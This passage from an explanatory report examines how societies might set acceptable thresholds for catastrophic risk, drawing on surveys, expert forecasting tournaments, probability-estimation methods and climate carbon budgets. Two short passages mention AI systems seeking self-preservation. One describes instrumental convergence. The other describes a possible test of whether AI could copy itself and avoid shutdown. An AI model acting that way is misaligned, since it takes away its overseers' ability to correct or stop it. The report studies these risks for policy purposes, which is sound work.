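But the patterns proved fragile when Otway and Cohen repeated the calculations with Starr's data. Starr had based the cube rule partly on miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. When they subtracted the $2 an hour that a miner would earn for the work itself, risk rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay for danger. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit had risk rising with the 1.8 power of the benefit. The curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and the position of one, natural hazards, was arbitrary because it had no benefit assigned to it. Without that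 point, risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. The fitted lines for voluntary and involuntary risks also crossed, so the ratio between them depended on the size of the benefit, and Otway and Cohen called any fixed ratio speculative.

Estimates of the benefits were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, while Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. Under the cube rule, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold.

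The method does not work for the collapse of a global civilisation. Accident records show how dangerous driving is, but there is no such record for collapse, so nobody can calculate the probability that people have supposedly accepted. Even better data would not show that people accept the risk, because they can drive less if they dislike the danger but cannot move out of range of a nuclear winter. If putting up with a risk counted as accepting it, any risk that governments imposed for long enough would become acceptable.

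In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and give an acceptable level of risk for each. The members generally thought the current risks were too high. They would accept more risk from activities with greater benefits, but the current risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits. People can evidently live with a danger for decades without finding it acceptable. However, one civic group doesn't represent a country, and the hazards its members judged kill some people while leaving society intact.

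### The Queensland survey

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians that asked about catastrophe. The survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). Of the respondents, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent supported a ten-year delay in developing advanced AI if it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Noetel gives no period or death toll for these risks, so they are hard to convert into a threshold.

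Most economic models allow a higher risk than the 1% that people refused. A 40-year-old with 43 years left, who cared only about living as long as possible, would accept up to a 32% chance of immediate death in exchange for another 20 years of life. In the simplest of Charles Jones's examples, a planner would accept a 20% risk of extinction to lengthen lives from 80 years to 100. The people who refused 1% may want humanity to continue for its own sake, or object to gambling with other people's lives. They may also have doubted that the benefits would arrive. Only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and a refusal based on that distrust doesn't show how much risk someone would accept for a benefit they believed in.

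Support for delay is hard to interpret because it is easy to overlook the deaths that advanced AI could prevent if it came sooner. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, lowering its probability by 4.5 percentage points saves about 37 million lives in expectation. But roughly 600 million people will die of all causes in a decade, and if advanced AI would have saved one in sixteen of them, the delay loses as many lives as it saves. Respondents might have been less keen to wait if they had seen this comparison. Supporting the delay also doesn't mean accepting the 0.5% risk that remains.

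### Is AI 4,000 times too risky?

Noetel contrasts the public's wish for aviation-level safety with expert forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. He doesn't show how he calculated this ratio, but he compares the danger to five Dreamliner jets crashing every day. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, or about 1,600 a day. Five full Dreamliners carry roughly that many people, so the ratio appears to compare expected deaths per year.

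A 2% risk produces that number only under certain assumptions about how many people the catastrophe would kill. The table spreads the risk evenly over 75 years and uses a population of 8.2 billion.

| What the 2% consists of | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of aviation deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies | 219,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.4% chance that everyone dies, 1.6% that a tenth do | 612,000 | 4,100 |
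| Everyone dies | 2.2 million | 15,000 |

The claimed ratio of 4,000 is therefore plausible if extinction makes up a fifth of the risk. Extinction would then account for about 70% of the expected deaths, so the ratio depends mainly on the least certain part of the forecast.

The comparison also sets aviation's worldwide death toll against a danger to everyone. If 600,000 deaths a year were spread equally across the world's population, each person's yearly risk of dying would be about 1 in 13,700. At Noetel's figure of 1 in 30 million per flight, a person would have to take six flights a day to run the same risk. For someone who flies ten times a year, AI would be about 220 times as dangerous as flying, not 4,000 times, though that is still alarming. The aviation figure also counts actual deaths, while the AI figure is a forecast.

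It is also unclear what the 94% were asking for. They may have wanted AI to cause no more than 150 expected deaths a year, which would limit the chance of extinction to about 1 in 55 million a year. Or they may have wanted AI to meet the design standard for aircraft systems, which would limit it to about 1 in 114,000 a year for an AI that ran continuously, a chance nearly 500 times higher. Most respondents probably meant only that AI should be very safe.

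Neither reading fits easily with the answers about the 1% risk. A cap of 150 expected deaths a year allows a 1 in 73,000 chance, over 75 years, of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. Half the respondents did not refuse the 1% risk, which is hundreds of times larger, when it came with benefits. Since 94% wanted aviation-level safety, at least 44% of the sample gave both answers. They may have seen no conflict, because the aviation question included no benefit in exchange for extra risk.

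### What the wording does

Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction seems to have had little effect on which issues American voters wanted politicians to deal with. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, so only about 2% thought it likely and did list AI. Roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction therefore listed AI, compared with about 5% of the rest, though rounding makes these last figures imprecise.

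These answers don't show that a quarter of Americans find extinction acceptable. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Some respondents may have used "likely" loosely, expected extinction to come long after their deaths, or thought that no politician could prevent it.

Polls with milder wording found much higher percentages. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that in September about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that later that month 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but much of the gap between 27% and 73% probably comes from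 the wording, because a person can be concerned about an outcome and still think it unlikely.

Different groups give different answers even to identically worded questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

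Answers are also hard to interpret when surveys ask for a number instead of an attitude. Otway and Cohen pointed out that people respond to risks as they perceive them and are poor intuitive statisticians. Many people would call both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 "very unlikely", but the first is a hundred times the second, which is the British upper line for the yearly probability of a nuclear accident with 100 deaths. Researchers could check whether respondents notice the size of a risk by offering some of them a cut from 5% to 0.5% and others a cut from 0.05% to 0.005%. The smaller cut prevents a hundredth as many expected deaths. If 80% of each group supported a ten-year delay, they would be reacting to the tenfold improvement, and researchers would learn almost nothing about what level of risk they accept.

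Surveys on climate change and war tend to measure worry, which makes them even harder to turn into thresholds. *Australia in 2050* reports that nearly a third of almost 2,000 Australians surveyed about climate change in 2025 were very or extremely concerned about social and economic collapse within 25 years. A July 2025 survey asked Australians to rate the seriousness of 15 potential threats over the next decade. About three-quarters saw AI as a threat, according to Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025), and the use of AI to attack Australians was among the five most serious concerns. Someone could worry equally about climate change, war and AI and still tolerate very different probabilities of each, because they value cheap energy, nuclear deterrence and new medicines differently.

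### Who may set the limit

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue against letting a small group decide which risks humanity should take. Their objection applies to leaving the number to specialists, even if the public's answers are this unstable. They object in particular to the influence of what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines the hope of transcending human biology with the view that the number of future lives should dominate policy. Its supporters cluster in a few elite universities and the San Francisco Bay Area, and wealthy donors fund much of their work. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but argue that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is dangerous to let one group decide everyone's fate by its own theory. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists,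 who judge acts by their results.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about which risk to take. Cremer and Kemp's example is Nick Bostrom's proposal for extreme surveillance to stop anyone from using a catastrophic technology. Some people would welcome the protection, but others would fear a permanent tyranny more than the original danger. Similarly, some people would see slowing technology as a safety measure, while a transhumanist would see it as a threat to humanity's future. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, so a public process might produce a limit on extinction risk more easily than one on the broader category of existential catastrophe.

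The case for letting experts decide is strongest on factual questions, such as whether a strangelet would be stable or how much soot a burning city would produce, because a majority vote cannot answer them. *Science, Values, & Risk* describes a common view that experts deal with real risks while the public's perceptions are emotional and irrational. But expertise does not settle the choice of a threshold. Growiec and Prettner's break-even risk depends heavily on relative risk aversion, and no measurement shows which attitude a society ought to take towards its own extinction, so an expert who picks a value for risk aversion is making that choice for other people.

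A regulator might have a better claim to set the threshold than a panel of scientists or poll respondents. Elected politicians can choose the tolerable level, as British ministers did for Canvey Island, and a specialist body can then judge whether a particular activity meets it. Many voters seem comfortable with that kind of delegation, since 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies. An official limit would also be steadier than one tied to polls, which could change with an election even if the danger did not. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

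Cremer and Kemp's argument exposes a weakness in delegation. Experts' values also affect the estimates that the regulator compares with the limit, because experts decide which outcomes count as catastrophic and which speculative dangers to take seriously. If the same small community defines the harm, estimates its probability and advises on the threshold, a final parliamentary vote adds little. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of hazards from the ethics of extinction as far as possible, and to supplement surveys with public deliberation. Unlike a short questionnaire, deliberation would give people time to learn what a 1 in 100,000 risk means and to hear what they would lose by refusing it.

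### People who have no say

Even a perfectly run Australian assembly would represent only about 0.3% of humanity. The United States has about 4%, so if its government accepted a risk of human extinction, about 96% of the people exposed would live elsewhere. Their governments might have rejected the same risk, especially if most of the profits would go to American companies.

Requiring everyone's consent would not solve this. Among 8 billion people, somebody will object to any project and somebody will object to stopping it, so a universal veto would block both the technology and a ban on it. Governments could instead negotiate a limit by treaty, although people in undemocratic states would have consented only in name.

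Future people cannot take part in the decision. If a collapse left survivors, their descendants would live, perhaps for centuries, in a poorer and more dangerous world. They could reasonably object that an earlier generation had enjoyed the benefits of the gamble and left them with the losses. A contractualist such as Finneron-Burns can reply that people who are never born have no complaint about extinction, but that reply fails for a collapse with survivors, because their descendants would exist.

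Future people could also object to excessive caution, for example if their ancestors refused a small risk and so never developed a cure for a common disease. A parliament could appoint a guardian to represent them, but the guardian would have to guess how much risk future people would want their ancestors to take for a richer or healthier world. People alive today disagree widely about that trade-off even when it concerns their own lives.

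## Can the probability be estimated well enough to compare with a threshold?

Anyone setting a limit on the risk of collapse needs an estimate to compare with it, but has no accident record to consult. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups and usefulness for policy. Every method scored low or very low on at least one criterion.

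Some estimates use no evidence about particular hazards. The "doomsday argument" rests on the assumption that people alive today are a random sample of all humans who will ever live, which makes it unlikely that we are among the first few percent. One version gives a 20% chance that humanity will die out within the next century, while another gives less than a 2.5% chance that it will do so within 5,100 years. Beard and colleagues rate such arguments very low on every criterion except accessibility, but think they could provide a starting probability to adjust using evidence.

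### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

Where there is a record of smaller disasters, researchers can estimate how often larger ones occur by fitting a curve to the record and extending it. They have done this for solar flares, influenza and biological attacks, often assuming that frequency falls by a fixed factor with each tenfold increase in size.

Suppose that some kind of disaster kills at least a million people once every 50 years on average. If frequency is inversely proportional to the death toll, a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity happens about once in 41,000 years. If frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of the death toll, the interval is only about 1,400 years. A handful of million-death events is too few to show which relationship is right. F-N criteria are just as sensitive to the slope of this relationship, which they set by value judgement,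 but estimating the probability requires measuring the slope, and nobody has enough data to do that.

Even short extrapolations can be badly wrong. Two sets of researchers estimated the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic. Both combined the chance that a worker catches the virus with the chance that it then escapes containment, yet their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. A gap that large could put one estimate 100 times above ONR's upper line for accidents with 100 or more deaths and the other 1,000 times below its lower line.

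Past records also tend to miss rare events. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, a century of records has a 67% chance of containing no impact. Counting near misses helps with asteroids, but no record can include a disaster that would have left nobody to write it. Conditions change too. *Extinction of the human species* reports a warning from the researcher Seth Baum about the bound of 1 in 870,000 a year for natural extinction, which comes from the survival of the genus *Homo*. Early humans did not depend on power grids and global trade, so their survival is weak evidence of how modern civilisation would cope with the same hazards.

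### Building up a disaster from its parts

Analysts can use a fault tree to estimate the probability of a disaster without records of the whole event. They start with the disaster and work backwards to the failures that could cause it, noting where several must coincide and where any one would be enough. They then multiply and add the probabilities of these failures to get the probability of the disaster. Researchers have built such trees for accidental nuclear war and for AI.

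Estimation is difficult mainly because failures are often connected. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both safeguards, they fail together about once in 10,000 times. A Bayesian network can represent these connections because it lets the probability of each event depend on the others. Beard and colleagues rate it more highly than a fault tree for rigour and uncertainty. But they found no one who had used it to estimate existential risk directly, and when evidence is sparse the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Neither method can include a failure that the analyst has not thought of.

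Scientists can also adapt large models of the climate, epidemics or asteroid orbits. Beard and colleagues rate this approach highly on everything except accessibility. It worked well for asteroid 2024 YR4 because the laws of motion are known and new observations kept arriving. But most climate models were not designed to study catastrophes. If an unusual run ends in disaster, the danger may be real, or the model may have failed under conditions in which it has not been tested. Climate models calculate temperatures and rainfall, so someone still has to judge whether governments and food supplies would survive them.

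### Asking experts

Forty-five percent of the sources in the review relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Beard and colleagues find that individual experts seldom report their uncertainty or train themselves to judge it, although a few hours of practice can make most people's stated confidence much more reliable.

Surveys can cancel out individual errors, but only if the errors are independent, and respondents who attend the same conferences may share mistakes. Medians for different questions can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 90%, 10% and 50%. Multiplying the two medians gives a 25% risk of extinction, but multiplying each expert's own two figures gives 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%.

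Expert estimates of the risk from AI vary enormously. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was framed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Not knowing the arguments may make experts less concerned, or those who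 already find the arguments plausible may be more likely to study them.

Beard and colleagues favour structured methods, in which experts explain their estimates to each other and revise them. In the Delphi technique, a facilitator collects anonymous estimates and reasons, circulates a summary and asks again. Careful questioning can matter as much as this exchange. When David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, they initially disputed that it could happen. He then asked what properties such a disease would need, and all but one gave usable estimates.

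Giving more weight to people with good track records would improve the estimate further, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. Even superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy, are noticeably less accurate when forecasting more than a year ahead. Betting markets give people little reason to bet on extinction, because no one could collect the winnings.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

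Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters wait decades to learn whether they were right. The Forecasting Research Institute tried a different design in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then joined mixed teams. Clancy reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

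The institute paid for persuasive arguments and for accuracy. It could not yet check forecasts of distant events, so for these it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it measures knowledge of other people's opinions. Those who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. However, Rose Hadshar and the institute point out that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

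The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1% for the same outcomes. The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

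*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of argument. The participants may have been unrepresentative. Readers of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on existential risk.

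In a separate survey of the public, estimates were about a million times lower when the institute asked for the probability of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who are more used to probabilities. Even if the effect on them were only a hundredth as large, changing the format would change their estimates by a factor of 10,000.

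The institute then held a longer discussion with fewer people, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. For eight weeks, 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI discussed it with 11 who were concerned. They estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused the changes in their estimates.

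Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their estimates. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

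Early results have not shown whom to trust either. By September 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and a simple extrapolation of existing trends did at least as well as the typical individual. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. The experts' closer forecast may be a reason to trust them more on AI, but across the tournament people's accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

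### One million deaths or $100 billion

A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives much higher figures because it covers much smaller harms. Between September and November 2025, 272 AI experts from 37 countries took part in a three-round Delphi study of 24 kinds of risk. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. If organisations and governments continued as they were, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 remained at 5% or more.

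"Catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 800 times as many deaths. The financial threshold is lower still in practical terms. It is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded it in 2005 with about $125 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks already seemed to cost more than that each year.

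They argue that many frameworks for managing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. This is certainly true if the catastrophe is a million deaths, since the yearly risk would be about 2,000 times ONR's upper line for 100 deaths. But an expert who expected expensive cyberattacks and no deaths could have given the same 10%, and nuclear safety limits don't cover that outcome. Nobody can tell from the published figure how much of it refers to deaths.

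The probabilities of the 18 risks also can't be combined into one. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories overlap, so one AI-designed pathogen could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The study reports means, whereas the tournament reported medians. If four people say 1% and a fifth says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is nearly 11%.

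### The estimates side by side

The most recent large forecasting exercise on nuclear war also uses a lower death-toll threshold than the tournament. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) centres on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. It surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, and the experts' median was 5%, according to a summary from the Harvard Kennedy School.

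The table includes Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* (2020), which were his own considered judgements and are now mainly of historical interest. Where a cell has two figures, the lower comes from superforecasters or sceptics and the higher from experts or the concerned group.

| Risk | Source | Harm | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 0.1% |
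| Nuclear war | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 4% |
| Nuclear war | Tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.074% / 0.55% |
| Nuclear war | Williams and colleagues, experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | By 2045 | 5% |
| AI | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% |
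| AI | Tournament, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% / 12% |
| AI | Tournament, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.38% / 3% |
| AI | Follow-up, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% / 20% |
| AI (dangerous capabilities) | Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable damage | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% |

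The estimated probability of collapse can depend more on how collapse is defined than on which hazard is considered. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Whether a government worried more about nuclear weapons or AI would therefore depend on which of these outcomes its threshold covered.

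Climate change has only one row because numerical estimates of its worst outcomes are scarce, so the lack of rows is not evidence that the risk is small. The tournament covered temperatures and green technology, but its published comparison of catastrophic risks has no separate line for climate change. *Extinction of the human species* reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction very low, while the researcher Luke Kemp and colleagues think scientists have neglected the worst cases.

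These figures are too old to settle the question for AI. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT was released, and some members of the concerned group lowered their estimates in 2023 because politicians had begun to pay attention. In October 2026, after reading about the danger, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he was far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He added that some circles do not consider it extreme to put the chance of extinction within five years at 30%.

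### When the safety argument might be wrong

Estimates of a few percent are uncertain because people disagree. Estimates of one in a quadrillion have a different problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the theory, the model and the arithmetic behind it are right. If $A$ means that the argument is sound and $X$ is the disaster, the total probability is

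$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a $10^{-15}$ chance of destroying the Earth. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. Then

$$P(X) \approx 10^{-15} + (10^{-3} \times 10^{-4}) \approx 10^{-7}$$

The risk is about 100 million times larger than the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the calculation until it gives $10^{-20}$ would barely change the total.

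A 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw in the physicists' argument is a low estimate. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would barely react. The other input, the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if the argument fails, is a guess and could be far too high, since an experiment can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. But even if that chance were one in a million, the total risk would be $10^{-10}$, still 100,000 times the calculated risk.

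A single argument therefore cannot show that an activity meets the strictest thresholds. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when the argument fails, showing that a risk is below Adrian Kent's $10^{-15}$ would require an argument with less than a one in a trillion chance of being flawed. For his $10^{-22}$, the chance of a flaw would have to be below $10^{-19}$. ONR's upper line of 1 in 100,000 would allow a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw, and a regulator could reasonably ask for that much confidence.

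The same reasoning doesn't prevent us from judging an activity too dangerous. Every estimate for AI in the table is billions of times higher than Kent's limits, so even an estimate that was 1,000 times too high would still be far above them once corrected.

### Independent arguments, safety margins and ranges

One way to reduce the danger of a flawed argument is to find another that doesn't share the flaw. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the probability that both are wrong is $10^{-8}$, and the total risk in the example falls from $10^{-7}$ to about $10^{-11}$. With three, it falls to about $10^{-15}$. The Brookhaven reviewers had two kinds of argument, one from established physics and one from the survival of the Moon, and both would have had to be wrong for a strangelet to cause a disaster.

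Independence is hard to guarantee, though. The same physicists may make the same oversight twice, or both arguments may rely on the same measurement. If one flaw in 100 undermined both arguments, the chance that both are wrong would be about one in a million, and the total risk would be $10^{-9}$ instead of $10^{-11}$. A review by people who want to find a mistake probably reduces the risk of a shared flaw more than another calculation by the original team.

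Engineers also use safety margins. If a regulator would tolerate a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and past estimates of such risks have been wrong by up to a factor of ten, it can require a calculated risk of 1 in a million. This works when the size of the errors is known, as with the strength of steel. It doesn't protect against a wrong theory, because the margin is calculated using the same theory. A physical precaution can help even if the theory is wrong. For example, a collider's operators can raise its energy in small steps and check for strange particles each time.

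When estimates vary widely, a decision-maker can compare the whole range with the threshold instead of choosing a single figure. Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports how likely an outcome is separately from its confidence in that estimate. Readers can then distinguish a well-supported 1% from a guess of 1%.

The tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 imply average annual risks of about 1 in 20,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 2,600 for experts. Both exceed ONR's upper line of 1 in 100,000, so a government that applied this line to AI would not need to know which group was right. Some sceptics in the follow-up reasoned similarly. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity.

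The disagreement does matter for other thresholds. Charles Jones's planner with a relative risk aversion of 3 would accept up to a 1.9% risk of extinction in return for faster growth. That planner would go ahead using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, but not the experts' 3%. The forecast period also matters. For the period up to 2030, superforecasters put the annual risk of extinction from AI at about 1 in 8 million, well below ONR's threshold, while the experts' estimate of about 1 in 40,000 was already above it.

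For extinction from nuclear war, the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold even over the whole period. The superforecasters' estimate is about 1 in 105,000 a year, just below the threshold, and the experts' is about 1 in 14,000, about seven times the threshold. More discussion seems unlikely to close that gap, so a threshold for such a risk also needs a rule about which end of the range to use. Aviation regulators use the cautious end, because the manufacturer has to prove that its aircraft is safe. Nuclear-armed states have no regulator to satisfy, and each can argue that giving up its weapons would be more dangerous than keeping them.

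## What probability of climate catastrophe does policy accept?

Climate policy attaches probabilities to its goals more openly than most fields do, but these are probabilities of reaching a temperature rather than of catastrophe. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments undertook to hold warming "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The treaty doesn't specify how likely success should be. Scientists add the probabilities afterwards by calculating carbon budgets, which are the amounts of carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping a given chance of staying below a given temperature.

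### How a carbon budget gets its probability

Warming rises almost in proportion to all the CO₂ that people have ever emitted. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, published in 2021, puts the best estimate at 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The remaining budget $B$, in thousands of billions of tonnes, is roughly

$$B = \frac{L - W - N}{k} - E$$

where $L$ is the temperature limit, $W$ the warming so far, $N$ the further warming expected from other gases and particles, and $k$ the warming per 1,000 billion tonnes. $E$ is a correction, mostly for CO₂ emitted since the date at which scientists measure $W$. For the 1.5°C limit in 2026, $W$ is 1.24°C (the average for the past decade), $N$ is 0.10°C and $E$ is 0.22. The best estimate of $k$ gives

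$$\frac{1.5 - 1.24 - 0.10}{0.45} - 0.22 \approx 0.136$$

or about 136 billion tonnes. There is about a one in six chance that $k$ is above 0.63, and at that value the budget is only about 34 billion tonnes. These results are close to the published budgets in Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), which are 130 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C and 30 billion for an 83% chance. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, so the first would last about three years and the second less than nine months.

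The IPCC's budgets, in billions of tonnes from the start of 2020, show how much a safer chance costs.

| Limit | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| 1.7°C | 850 | 700 | 550 |
| 2°C | 1,350 | 1,150 | 900 |

A 67% chance of staying below 2°C leaves a 33% chance of exceeding it. No nuclear regulator would accept such odds for a serious accident, but exceeding 2°C is not itself a societal collapse. If the pattern in the table continues, a budget of 1,150 billion tonnes would also give about an 83% chance of staying below 2.2°C, so roughly half of the 33% is warming between 2°C and 2.2°C. The budget does not show how bad the worst of the remaining outcomes might be, or how societies would respond.

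The percentages also leave out part of the uncertainty, because they mainly reflect how strongly temperature responds to CO₂. The IPCC lists separately the uncertainty about what the climate will do after emissions reach net zero, which could move a budget by 420 billion tonnes in either direction. When the team behind the 2026 figures allowed for this and averaged the results of two simple climate models, the 83% budget for 1.5°C fell to minus 220 billion tonnes, meaning that an 83% chance would require taking CO₂ out of the air. Every budget also assumes that the world keeps to it, so a "67% chance" does not account for the possibility that governments fail to act.

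### Britain's 1% limit on 4°C

One official adviser, Britain's Committee on Climate Change, gave a figure for the acceptable chance of extreme warming. The committee is required by law to recommend national limits on emissions. Its report *Building a low-carbon economy* (2008) proposed that the world cut emissions enough to keep the central estimate of warming in 2100 as close to 2°C as possible, and to reduce the chance of "extremely dangerous" warming to very low levels, such as a less than 1% chance of reaching 4°C.

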